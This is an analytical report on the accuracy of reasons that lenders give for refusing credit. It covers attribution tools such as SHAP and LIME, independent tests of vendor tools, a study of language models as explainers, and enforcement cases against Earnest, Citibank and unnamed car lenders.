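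Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff for approval. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and to teach the applicant where she fell short. Comparing her with a very safe customer does neither well. Their argument is convincing, but FinRegLab found that practice varies. Attribution software often defaults to a random sample of the data used to build the model. Many lenders override this and use approved applicants, some use everyone who applied, and some use the highest score the model can give. Lenders that use the highest score don't have to change the reference when they move their cutoff. But this is a convenience for the lender, and applicants are refused for scoring below the cutoff, not for missing the highest score.

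Even a rule that the reference must be near the passing mark allows many different references. Agus Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, returned to this problem four years later in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026). Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files and trained a model that refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. One group was drawn at random from everyone near the passing mark. The other consisted of the near-passers most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how the model sorted them.

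Changing from one set to the other changed the top reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. The researchers also eliminated the model's errors by replacing it with the true risk formula behind the simulation, which changed the top reason for only about 7 percent. At least in this simulation, then, the choice of set affected the reasons in a lender's letters much more than the model's errors did, and improving the model would not remove that variation.

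One of the applicants had recently been more than 90 days late on an account and was using 53 percent of her card limit. The random near-passers also used 53 percent on average, and only about half had any late payments. Compared with them, late payments were her top reason, with a share of 1.87, and card use counted very slightly in her favour. The similar near-passers had all paid late at some point but used only 27 percent of their limits. Compared with this group, card use came first with 1.14 and late payments fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the change was large, so she isn't typical.

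The shares added up exactly both times, to 1.76 and 1.75. Sudjianto and Burakov conclude that exact addition shows only that the calculation has accounted for the chosen comparison, not that the lender compared her with the right people.

Each set has its merits. Similar applicants who narrowly passed show the applicant how she differs from people in her position who got the loan, which is probably what she most wants to know. But choosing people who had also paid late removes most of the effect of her late payments from the explanation. A separate calculation of how much each part of her file added to her true risk, given the rest, put late payments at 2.01 and card use at 1.05.

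The shares add up for every possible reference, including one that a lender picked to keep an embarrassing factor out of its letters. Buyers and examiners of an explanation tool therefore can't detect such a choice by checking the sum, though the check is easy and a seller can truthfully advertise that the tool passes it. An examiner would have to ask who the reference applicants were and rerun the calculation with others.

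### Two sellers who call each other's reasons inaccurate

Lenders can buy all this instead of building it themselves. The credit bureau Equifax sells NeuroDecision, a neural network in which each input variable can push the score in only one direction, so a larger overdue debt can never improve it. Zest AI sells lenders machine-learning models and explains them with methods based on Shapley values. Each company has published arguments against the other's type of product.

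McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, all of whom worked for Equifax, make the company's case in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. They write that unconstrained models produce "nonsensical" explanations in every case they examined. Their strongest evidence, however, is about proxy models, which are simpler models that a lender trains to imitate the real one and then explains in its place. They built a proxy for a NeuroDecision model, and the two lists of reasons differed for 95 percent of consumers. That figure overstates the harm because it includes lists that differ only in order. But one consumer's top reason from the proxy was card use, which was not among the top four reasons from the model that had scored her. She would have received a letter similar to the false balances letter, without anyone intending to deceive her. FinRegLab also says that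 lenders should not use proxies for these notices.

In a more striking comparison, 99.79 percent of the reasons from an unconstrained neural network differed in content or order from those of Equifax's NeuroDecision. But the two models score people differently, so faithful explanations of them should often differ too. The figure measures how much the network's reasons differ from those of NeuroDecision, which Equifax has assumed to be right.

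McBurnett and colleagues also give examples of strange behaviour in their unconstrained network, where a larger overdue debt raised the credit score. One consumer's top reason was the share of a loan she still owed, although paying the loan down would have lowered her score in that model. These are worrying faults in the model, and an explanation should reveal them. The researchers more or less concede this at the end, where they write that the issue is how a model is built and not how it is explained. They require a good reason to be "logical and actionable", which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

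Still, the constraint changes the model so that the true reasons are also ones that people can believe, which leaves the lender less tempted to replace an odd reason with a better-sounding one. Applicants can also tell which way to move, though the law does not require the lender to tell them in the letter. According to FinRegLab, some lenders add such constraints for this purpose. The constraints would be wrong for a variable that is truly bad at both extremes, such as the number of credit accounts. In that case, a lender does better to write separate reasons for too few and too many.

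McBurnett and colleagues also argue that a defensible explanation cannot use any other consumer's data, and they prefer to compare each applicant with the best possible score. Their rule would exclude both examples in the CFPB commentary, which compare the applicant with averages for other people. Their preferred reference also suits their product better than its rivals. When they set every variable in an unconstrained model to its supposedly best value, some real consumers scored higher than this "perfect" applicant. This is a good reason not to use a perfect applicant as the reference for such a model, but it is not an objection to using approved applicants.

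Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper, replies to what it calls legacy players in the industry, and cites Sudjianto among the advocates of models simple enough to interpret directly. It says that choosing such a model almost always means giving up significant accuracy. Its evidence is the gains lenders made when they replaced older models, but it does not compare constrained and unconstrained machine learning. The comparisons that exist found little or no loss of accuracy. On loans from a European lender, McBurnett and colleagues found that NeuroDecision and an unconstrained model separated good borrowers from bad almost equally well, scoring 0.421 and 0.424 on a common scale, although the unconstrained model used 80 variables and NeuroDecision 30. In the Wells Fargo simulation, the constrained network did slightly better on new data. Neither result is conclusive, because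 Equifax had a commercial interest in NeuroDecision and Wells Fargo's data were artificial.

The white paper also rejects "drop one", the method of removing or changing a single variable to see how far the score moves, because it cannot account for variables that interact. This objection is sound, as the penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad shows. But Shapley values can also leave out the factor most worth correcting, as they do with the penalty that applies only when both factors are bad, so it is hard to accept Zest AI's claim that they are the only defensible way to explain a machine-learning model. In an earlier opinion piece in American Banker, the company complained that rival methods change an applicant's data and so explain "situations that would never happen in the real world". The Wells Fargo version of the Shapley calculation also changes an applicant's data each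 time it scores a hybrid applicant.

Zest AI reports a test on one real lending model. It takes a refused applicant and one of the reasons given for refusing her, say recent late payments, and replaces the variables behind that reason with values from approved borrowers. It then scores her again and draws up a new list of reasons. The reason passes if her score improves and the reason drops off the list. In the white paper's invented example, Marie's estimated chance of default falls from 58 to 27 percent when her late payments are removed. On the real model, the average improvement for the eight reasons reported ranged from 15 percent for overdue accounts in collection to 53 percent for credit limits, and every reason fell by at least five places.

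This test is better than asking whether the reasons sound sensible, and it would catch the balances letter, but it has weaknesses. Replacing one factor and watching the score is the "drop one" method applied to a group of variables, so the company is testing its explanations with a method it rejects for producing them. The fall in rank is also weak evidence if Zest AI calculates its reasons by comparison with approved borrowers. A factor that matches the reference has a Shapley value of zero by definition, so giving the applicant approved borrowers' values will push the factor down the list whether or not it was a principal reason. The published results are also averages, which do not show how many individual letters failed.

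The biggest gap is that the test examines only the reasons already in the letter. A letter to Shanklin and colleagues' invented applicant would pass, because correcting her late payments or her inquiries does improve her score, even though the letter leaves out two factors that matter more. A lender with access to the model could close the gap by running the same replacement on every factor and counting how often an omitted factor made a bigger difference than a listed one.

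## A test of the explanation tools sold to lenders

When a company tests its own explanations, as Zest AI did, it chooses the method and decides which results to publish. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), first published in 2022 and updated in July 2023, tested such tools from outside. Blattner and Spiess, two Stanford economists, worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. Seven companies that sell software for building or explaining models took part, including Zest AI. The economists knew of no other independent public evaluation of these tools for consumer lending. By July 2023, lenders were using machine-learning models to decide credit applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

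### Four reasons for each of 3,000 people

The researchers used credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. They built four models to predict who would default within two years. The two simple models, a small neural network and a logistic regression (which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability), used 44 input variables. The two complex models, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model (which combines many small decision trees), used 652.

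The cutoff for approval was a 10 percent chance of default. The researchers drew 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would have refused, and each tool had to identify the four variables that did most to cause each refusal. They chose four because letters to applicants rarely list more.

Five of the companies supplied reasons, and the researchers ran four open-source tools themselves. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. LIME generates cases similar to the applicant's, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the cases closest to the applicant's. The variables that matter most in that formula become the reasons, so their accuracy depends on how closely the formula matches the model.

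Nobody knew the correct reasons, so Blattner and Spiess devised two tests that do without them:

- The *nearest neighbour test* finds another applicant whose values on the four named variables are as close as possible to those of the refused applicant. If those variables explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too.
- The *perturbation test* changes the four named variables in the applicant's favour, where possible, and runs the model again. If they explain the refusal, her predicted risk should fall a long way.

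The researchers also ran both tests on four variables picked at random, to give the tools something to beat.

The first test, of whether the four variables are enough, resembles sufficiency, and the second resembles comprehensiveness. A false reason can pass the first test. If a model ignores card balances, but people with high balances also tend to pay late, the neighbour with high balances will probably be refused too. Lowering the balances and rerunning the model would reveal the mistake, because the score would not change.

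### How the tools did

The table gives the average result for each kind of tool.

| How the four reasons were chosen | Complex models: neighbours accepted (lower is better) | Complex models: approved after the changes (higher is better) | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each variable raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
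| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than picking variables at random. Changing the variables it identified raised the predicted risk by about one percentage point on average, while changing those identified by the best group of SHAP tools lowered it by four points. The main version of the test made as many changes as possible, including some that might hurt the applicant, which may partly explain LIME's result. But a second version without the harmful changes produced a similar pattern.

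The logistic regression results are less clear. SHAP did better on the nearest neighbour test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. Which tool is more faithful therefore depends on the measure, as it did with Shanklin and colleagues' made-up model. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME may do better here because its simple formula suits a simple model. The evidence against LIME therefore comes from the complex models, which most need an explanation tool.

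Two of the six SHAP tools, one from a company and one run by the researchers, are missing from the table because they ranked variables by the size of their effect and ignored its direction. A SHAP value is positive if the variable raised the applicant's risk and negative if it lowered it. Without that distinction, a long credit history that counted strongly in an applicant's favour could appear among the main reasons for refusing her. She might not notice, because a US refusal letter can list just "length of credit history" without indicating whether it helped or hurt her.

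With those two tools, the complex models accepted between 15 and 24 percent of the neighbours, and at most 6 percent with any of the other four. The way a tool sorts its results can evidently matter a lot, even when the method is the same. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored direction when sorting, which may explain some of LIME's poor results.

### What lenders were being offered

Three of the five company tools were in the better group. Overall, the company tools did no better or worse than the free ones, and the choice of method mattered more than who ran it. Lenders may have had other good reasons to pay, such as technical support, but on this evidence they were not getting more faithful explanations for their money.

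These companies all sold to lenders with the same legal duty to give accurate reasons, yet their tools ranged from quite faithful to barely better than chance. The duty had not driven the weaker methods out of the market. It may have made them less popular, but the study has no sales figures to show whether lenders preferred the better tools.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Some companies took on tasks they did not offer to clients, so a bad result may not describe a product that any lender could buy. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some variables, which made it harder for the companies to use what they knew about lending. The LIME averages come from one company tool and two that the researchers ran. Without a list of correct reasons, the tests could show whether one tool did better than another, or better than chance, but not whether any tool had found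 the most important variables.

Blattner and Spiess also masked the companies' names and changed the labels from one part of the study to the next. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but lenders could not use the results to choose a supplier, so a company whose tool did badly did not risk losing customers over it.

FinRegLab reported in 2026 that lenders had since moved increasingly to methods based on Shapley values, often in versions designed for a particular type of model. But its guide draws on the experience of large banks, and smaller lenders depend more on outside suppliers.

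The guide suggests that banks ask a supplier whether and how it has tested its method for producing reasons, and what it found. Suppliers vary widely in how much they will disclose, and some withhold details to protect their intellectual property. The bank remains responsible for its letters no matter how much the supplier discloses.

FinRegLab also describes a perturbation test much like Zest AI's, except that the lender also repeats the test for reasons that did not make the list. A bank that got such results from its suppliers would know how each named product had performed, which readers of the 2023 study could not learn.

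### Why fixing all four reasons is rarely enough

Even with the better SHAP tools, the complex models would still have refused 87 percent of the rejected applicants after all four named variables had improved. Many of these applicants started far from the cutoff. The models also spread their predictions over hundreds of variables, so any four have limited influence. In addition, the test kept every change within the range of values found in the data.

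Blattner and Spiess also asked the companies to find a small set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, a task that goes beyond what the law requires. This proved very hard. For the logistic regression, one tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were bigger than any that occurred over a year in the data. For the XGBoost model, the most successful tool got 98 percent of applicants approved, with an average of 235 changes per person. For the large neural network, the best result was 73 percent, with 538 changes.

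No letter could list 235 changes, but an applicant would not need to make each one separately. If she paid off a credit card, her balance, her average balance over six months, the share of her available credit in use and many related variables would all improve. The researchers argue that a tool that examines variables one at a time does not account for which of them will move together when a person changes her behaviour. Predicting that requires information about cause and effect, which credit records alone cannot provide.

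The reasons for a refusal were also poor advice about what to change. For the complex models, a typical applicant's four reasons shared only one variable with the changes the same company suggested. For more than a third of applicants, there was no overlap. Some of this is unavoidable, because a short credit history may be the true reason for a refusal, and an applicant can do little about it except wait. But the notice is also supposed to teach applicants how to do better, and a list of four variables may explain a refusal well without teaching them that.

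The tests covered only the variables, not the step in which a lender turns them into the reason codes that applicants read. Blattner and Spiess expect this step to lose more information when the model is complex, since hundreds of variables have to fit into about four phrases. But grouping variables can also help by keeping near-identical reasons from filling the letter. Applicants may still not understand the result, and FinRegLab found that few lenders test their wording on customers.

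### Agreement between tools

A lender without the time to test its tool might buy a second one and check whether the two give the same reasons. Blattner and Spiess counted how many of the four variables any two tools shared for the same applicant and the same model. On the complex models, the better SHAP tools shared 1.8 of the four on average, and the LIME tools shared 0.3. On the logistic regression, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1.

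The more faithful tools agreed more, but the check has limits. The better tools all used some form of SHAP, so they would probably share any fault in it. Even tools using the same method on the same model disagreed about more than half of the reasons. One cause is that many of the 652 variables measure nearly the same thing, so two tools can pick different measures of late payment. Another is that suppliers make different choices, such as one company's decision to consider only variables that always push the score in a single direction.

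Agreement improved when the variables were sorted into broader classes. With 14 classes, such as credit limit and age of account, the better SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 of four reasons for the complex models and the LIME tools on 1.5. With four classes, based on the type of loan, the figures were 3.1 and 2.4. Some of that improvement is real, since two measures of late payment give an applicant much the same information. But any two lists will look more alike if the categories are broad enough, and reason codes are broad categories. A lender that compared finished letters would therefore see more agreement than one that compared the variables behind them.

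Even a perfectly faithful tool would give different reasons for different models. The XGBoost model and the large neural network predicted default about equally well, but when the better SHAP tools explained both models' predictions for the same applicant, the two sets of reasons had only about 1.2 in common on average.

### Agreement after retraining

Reasons can change even when a lender retrains the same kind of model on the same data. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 card accounts in Taiwan. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their accuracy was almost the same. They then used SHAP to rank 79 variables by overall importance in each model.

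The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. The middle ranks were much less stable. One variable, which recorded whether a customer was carrying a balance in August 2005, took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st.

These rankings cover all customers together, so they do not show how often an individual's reasons would change. The first reason in a letter may often be one of the stable variables. The third or fourth could more easily come from the middle of the rankings, because a variable that matters little for most customers can matter a lot for one of them.

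Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender uses an unstable variable in an explanation to customers. That is sensible if it means examining the model more closely. Leaving the variable out of the letter would be a mistake, because the lender has to give the reasons for the refusal under the model it used, not the reasons that 100 similar models would have shared. A lender that dislikes depending on such a variable should change the model.

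Instability causes trouble for the applicant when she reapplies. She may spend a year working on the reasons in her letter, which were faithful to the lender's model at the time, only for the retrained model to give them less weight.

### Language models as writers of the reasons

A lender could also ask a language model to explain its lending decisions. This would be cheap, and the letters would read well. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons would be right. Geng, Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on about 39,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub, using 24 variables. They then gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a borrower's details and the predicted chance of default, and asked which four variables had contributed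 most to the prediction.

For the XGBoost model, the language models named between 10 and 23 percent of the four variables that SHAP ranked highest. Picking four of the 24 variables at random would get 17 percent right on average. Adding two worked examples to the request raised the language models' results to between 20 and 38 percent. Even then, only 5 of 1,500 answers had all four variables right, and 285 had none right.

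The results for the logistic regression ranged from 6 percent without examples to 52 percent with them. They are harder to interpret because the researchers calculated the correct answers by multiplying each variable's weight by its value. Unless the variables are first centred on their averages, this compares every borrower with an imaginary person whose values are all zero, including the credit score. The SHAP rankings are not definitive either, but they are a better standard. The credit model expected half of the 500 borrowers in each test to repay, so many of the explanations were not for likely refusals.

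All three language models are now outdated, and a newer one might guess better, but it would still be guessing, because the language models were given the borrower's details and the score but not the credit model that connected them. Geng and colleagues think they probably relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Those same ideas make an explanation plausible to readers. If a lender's model ignored card balances, a language model working this way might well produce the false letter about balances, and it could not detect the error. A language model that could run the credit model on altered applications could do much better, but it would be using an attribution method of its own.

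Geng and colleagues recommend that a lender calculate the reasons with an established method and use the language model only to put them into words. They tested part of this by giving language models the correct ranking and asking them to repeat it. The models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts. This was an easy test, though, because the instructions forbade them to rename or explain any variable, and a readable letter has to do both. A reader would also be unlikely to catch the one mistake, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". An applicant who tried to check that reason would look at the wrong part of her file.

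## Earnest Operations and the missing reasons in a drop-down menu

Blattner and Spiess did not test the step where a lender turns variables into printed phrases, and a Massachusetts case shows how reasons can go wrong there. In July 2025 the state settled with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans, over several practices, including giving applicants inaccurate reasons.

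The details come from the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the case. They are allegations, and no court ruled on them. Earnest denied them and denied breaking any state or federal law. According to the agreement, it settled to avoid the uncertainty of going to court.

### Choosing from the menu

When Earnest employees refused an application by hand, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu in the company's database. At various times the menu lacked some of the education variables that Earnest's models used to score applicants. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office named three: the type of degree, the rank of the school, and the school's cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a school's borrowers default on their loans. If the true reason was not on the menu, the employee chose a different reason from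 the menu.

Suppose a graduate was refused a loan because many former students of her college had defaulted. The menu has no option about colleges, so the employee picks "insufficient income". The graduate has no cause to doubt this, and she may wait for a pay rise that would not address the real reason for the refusal. This example is invented because the office published no letters. The office also did not count the inaccurate letters, and alleged only that the practice led to inaccurate reasons in some instances.

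Earnest also used software to generate reasons automatically. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without being able to see the model's reasons, and send an explanation. Employees using the menu might at least have known the true reason, even if they couldn't send it. With little but the application to go on, this employee would presumably look for whatever lenders usually dislike, much as the language models in Geng and colleagues' study probably did.

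Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, with variables and weights chosen by people and a separate subscore for the cohort default rate. Earnest could have read off how many points an applicant lost on each factor. The problem was that the menu lacked some reasons, not that the model was complex, so a better attribution method would not have helped. The sample forms in Regulation B have an "other" line for reasons they don't list, but Earnest's staff could choose only from the menu.

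*No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a lawyer's commentary for lenders, attributes the inaccurate notices partly to algorithms that could not explain their decisions. This explanation fits the software failures better than the drop-down menu.

Earnest used the cohort default rate in its refinancing model until September 2017. The Attorney General's Office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. If a letter had named the rate as a reason, an applicant or her lawyer could have asked which groups it hurt. The office did not allege that Earnest left education variables off the menu to hide them, and an oversight would explain the omission just as well, but the applicant would have been misled either way.

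### What the $2.5 million covered

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, which settled five sets of allegations:

- Loan officers had wide discretion to override the models, with no written policy on how to use it.
- The cohort default rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
- Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card.
- Its adverse action notices were inaccurate or not specific.
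- It did not test its models for discriminatory effects or take other reasonable precautions against discrimination.

The settlement does not divide the $2.5 million among the practices at issue, so the total does not show even roughly how much was for giving inaccurate reasons. The attorney general's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), leads with the harm to non-white and non-citizen borrowers and mentions the notices in a list of other practices.

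The Attorney General may spend the money on consumers or pay it into the state's general fund. The settlement does not require Earnest to send the true reasons to the people it refused, so someone whose college counted against her in 2017 may still believe what she read in her refusal letter.

### Whether Earnest must test its reasons

The remedies do deal with accuracy. Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and methods to confirm that its systems for choosing reasons are accurate. These must "enable validation of the accuracy of each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". This goes further than Regulation B, which does not prescribe a way of checking reasons. Checking individual letters could catch errors that disappear in averages like those Zest AI published.

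The settlement does not name a test or define "interpretable", which leaves both choices to Earnest. Earnest's methods must make validation possible, but the wording doesn't clearly require it to validate every notice. Earnest also reviews its own compliance, and using an outside reviewer is optional. It had 180 days for the review, then 90 days to correct any faults and 60 more to report to the state. The first report was therefore due by about June 2026, with annual reports for three years afterwards. The state does not have to publish any of them.

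The rules on record-keeping may be more useful. For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must also keep an inventory of its models, including their parameters and the dates it used them. These rules don't cover the reasons sent to the applicant, but Regulation B already requires lenders to keep those for 25 months. The state can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. An official with the model, the inputs and the letter to the applicant could run a perturbation test on any reason it gives.

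Earnest also agreed to stop using school rank and the cohort default rate, so the menu no longer needs the two missing entries for them. Earnest can still use the type of degree, which will need an entry if it lowers anyone's score.

### Car lenders that had not checked

Six months before the settlement, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported a related problem at car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal was based on the model's score. The lenders had also not validated that their selection methods produced accurate results.

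The examiners found that the lenders did not know whether their reasons were true. They did not report that any particular reason was false. Their finding is a smaller accusation, but perhaps a more worrying one, because it applies to every letter based on the model's score.

The CFPB's examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods for identifying the principal reasons. The lenders updated their policies and sent in reports on their validation work. The examiners were still reviewing those reports when the CFPB published its findings. The CFPB did not say what kind of test would be good enough. It also did not name the lenders, and there may have been only one, because it uses the plural even where a finding may concern a single institution.

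The Bureau had the skills to test the reasons itself. In examinations of credit card lenders described in the same report, its staff built alternative credit models to see whether less discriminatory ones could predict nearly as well. The report described no similar test for refusal letters.

The car lenders' reports may never have been fully reviewed. The *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which covers October 2024 to December 2025, states that the Bureau closed 1,477 of its 1,946 outstanding supervisory actions, which are instructions to firms to correct problems. It closed some because the firms had complied and others because the findings behind them no longer matched its priorities. It told the firms that they no longer had to report on those actions and that its earlier communications about violations were void. The Bureau also closed 66 of 80 open examinations.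 Because supervision is confidential, the report does not show whether the car lenders' cases were among those closed.

### How officials found the faults

The best-documented federal case over inaccurate reasons involves decisions made by employees, not a model. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank, employees who reviewed applications for store credit cards between 2015 and 2021 often refused people they took to be Armenian. They identified these applicants by surnames ending in -ian or -yan, especially if the applicant lived in or near Glendale, California.

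The letters had to give some other reason. In 2016 one employee asked another for "some reasons I can use", and the colleague suggested several. In 2018 an employee asked managers how to record the reasons for refusals, since the bank could not tell customers it was declining them for living in Glendale. Supervisors and trainers had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, so the CFPB would have had less evidence if everyone had obeyed. The CFPB also analysed the bank's data and found that Citibank had refused these applicants more often than similar applicants with other surnames.

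Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid a $24.5 million penalty and compensated applicants. Discrimination was the main charge here too, so this penalty is also a poor guide to what a lender would pay for giving a false reason. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) released the bank from its remaining obligations in October 2025 and waived any alleged failure to comply with them.

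In all three cases, the evidence came from inside the lender. Massachusetts officials learned what was on Earnest's menu and read its policies and staff messages. The CFPB's examiners looked for evidence that the car lenders had validated their reasons and did not find enough. In none of the published accounts did a refused applicant spot a false reason. A complaint may have prompted one of the inquiries, but it could not have proved much. Finding the gap in Earnest's menu required comparing the menu with the list of variables in the model, and applicants see neither.

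Applicants can sue, but the incentives are modest. According to the CFPB's current manual for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), an individual can win up to $10,000 in punitive damages, in addition to compensation for actual losses and legal costs. For a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Shared among 50,000 refused applicants, that is at most $10 each.

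A lender can also escape liability for a faulty notice if the error was inadvertent, the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors, and it corrected the error after discovering it. This defence covers clerical and electronic mistakes, but it would be harder to use when an employee deliberately picks a substitute reason from a menu.

Private suits over inaccurate reasons are hard to find. In April 2026, Top Class Actions (2026), a website that recruits people for lawsuits, was looking for applicants whose notices were vague, late or "seemed incorrect". Lawyers were investigating but had not filed a suit. The investigation also depends on applicants noticing something wrong, and the notices most likely to mislead are those that seem correct.

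### Discipline without public cases

Lenders may take the law seriously even though there are few public cases. A lender that corrects its methods after an examination may never appear in a court record, and the car lenders changed their policies without being publicly named. Other firms may act to avoid the same trouble. Metrey presents the Earnest settlement as a blueprint and recommends that lenders use interpretable models or systems that can accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. On this view, public cases are rare because lenders improve their letters in case an examiner asks about them.

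According to the examiners' manual, lenders also have some protection when they voluntarily test themselves. If a lender corrects any likely violation, the results can be privileged, which means that neither agencies nor applicants can use them against it. It is unclear whether the privilege would cover a test of refusal reasons, because it excludes information derived from loan files.

The argument has some force, but the car lenders don't fit it well. The CFPB told lenders in May 2022 that they must be able to validate their explanations, and these lenders still had not validated theirs when examiners arrived. They seem to have needed the examination itself, and examinations are becoming rare. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026) reported that the Bureau expected to carry out fewer than 70 in 2026, all remotely. It had averaged more than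 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024. That category may be broader than examinations, but the fall is steep either way.

The remaining examinations may also be less likely to find this kind of fault. The CFPB is concentrating on banks rather than other lenders, and on harms that consumers have complained about, but people rarely complain about a reason they believe. In November 2025 the CFPB promised that its examiners would stop "demanding expansive information they do not need". If examiners apply it strictly, they may not ask for a menu or a validation report unless they already suspect a problem.

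The Bureau is checking the notices as part of its work on "debanking", the refusal of financial services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, and its examiners still look for systematic failures to send them. But the checklist in the CFPB manual covers only whether a notice to a consumer gives specific, principal reasons or explains how to get them, not how the lender selected the reasons or whether it tested them. The false letter about card balances gives a specific reason, so an examiner who read only the letter would probably pass it. Examiners also collect policies, audits and sample files, and could ask for more, but a lender that prepares for the checklist will mainly learn to write specific letters.

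States can still bring their own cases. Massachusetts relied on its consumer protection law as well as the federal rules, and it can enforce that law regardless of the CFPB's priorities. But its investigation covered one lender, and some of the practices the state described had ended seven or eight years before the settlement.

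## Whether applicants and regulators can detect a misleading explanation

Applicants who are refused credit may miss false reasons for the refusal because few of them check. Some researchers have paid people to look for mistakes in credit decisions, and others have worked out what a regulator could achieve if it saw only a short summary of a lender's model.

### Five decisions, three of them wrong

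*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 8,860 adults recruited online. Each participant was asked to imagine being five different people applying for credit, and saw each applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation. Participants knew the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correctly accepting or challenging each decision.

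The algorithm was a small decision tree, which the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of its five decisions were right. The other three were refusals that it should not have made:

- *Wrong data.* The algorithm's records showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- *Too much weight on one variable.* The algorithm refused someone because of debt collection accounts alone. It ignored her income of £180,000 and the fact that she was using only 11 percent of her available credit.
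- *Relevant variables ignored.* The algorithm refused someone without considering an income of £280,000.

Participants could catch the first error by comparing the explanation with the profile, which they had been told to treat as correct. The other two errors were flaws in the decision logic. Nothing in the profile contradicted the explanation, so participants had to decide for themselves whether the lender should have refused such a person.

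Each participant received one of four explanations. The *data overview* listed everything the algorithm could have used, with its source and the average for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used it. The *key variables* explanation listed only what the algorithm considered, and showed how much and in which direction each item affected the decision. The third combined the key variables with their sources and averages, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

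The table gives the share of correct judgements with the data overview, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| | Data overview | Key variables | Combined | Combined, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one variable | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant variables ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

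People were good at finding wrong data whichever explanation they had. When the algorithm's logic was flawed, they objected less often the more they learned about how it worked. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered the share who challenged the overweighted variable from 71 to 59 percent. About 94 percent of every group accepted the one correct refusal, so the data overview did not simply make people more suspicious.

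The fuller explanations did teach people about the algorithm. Of those shown the data overview, 67 percent could name its most important variable, and the groups given fuller explanations scored 16 to 18 points higher. These groups were also more likely to feel confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and much more likely to say they had enough information. A lender that chose its explanations by surveying customers would therefore pick one that made them worse at catching its mistakes.

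Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results, which they call speculative. Wrong data may be easier to find when there is less to read, and people who see the decision logic may check whether the algorithm followed it without asking whether the logic makes sense. The second reason would explain why adding the rule did so much damage.

### What the participants did not have to do

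Every explanation in the experiment accurately described the algorithm, so the study measured whether people can recognise a bad decision when they have an honest explanation of it. Recognising a dishonest explanation is presumably harder. Every group received an explanation, so the results don't show whether any of the four was better than no explanation.

The two logic errors are also debatable. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it did not match their own prediction of missed payments, but they acknowledge that real lenders have other criteria. Some participants may have thought a lender was entitled to refuse a high earner with a debt in collection.

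Even the high score for wrong data probably overstates how well applicants would do in practice. Participants had the correct profile in front of them, and the algorithm had used the wrong entry, so every explanation included it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show her debts as too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her that she would have passed with a lower ratio, she may notice the mistake. But data errors are more or less random, and nothing ensures that the explanation she gets will be about the faulty entry. The counterfactual explanations that the European Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* have the same limitation.

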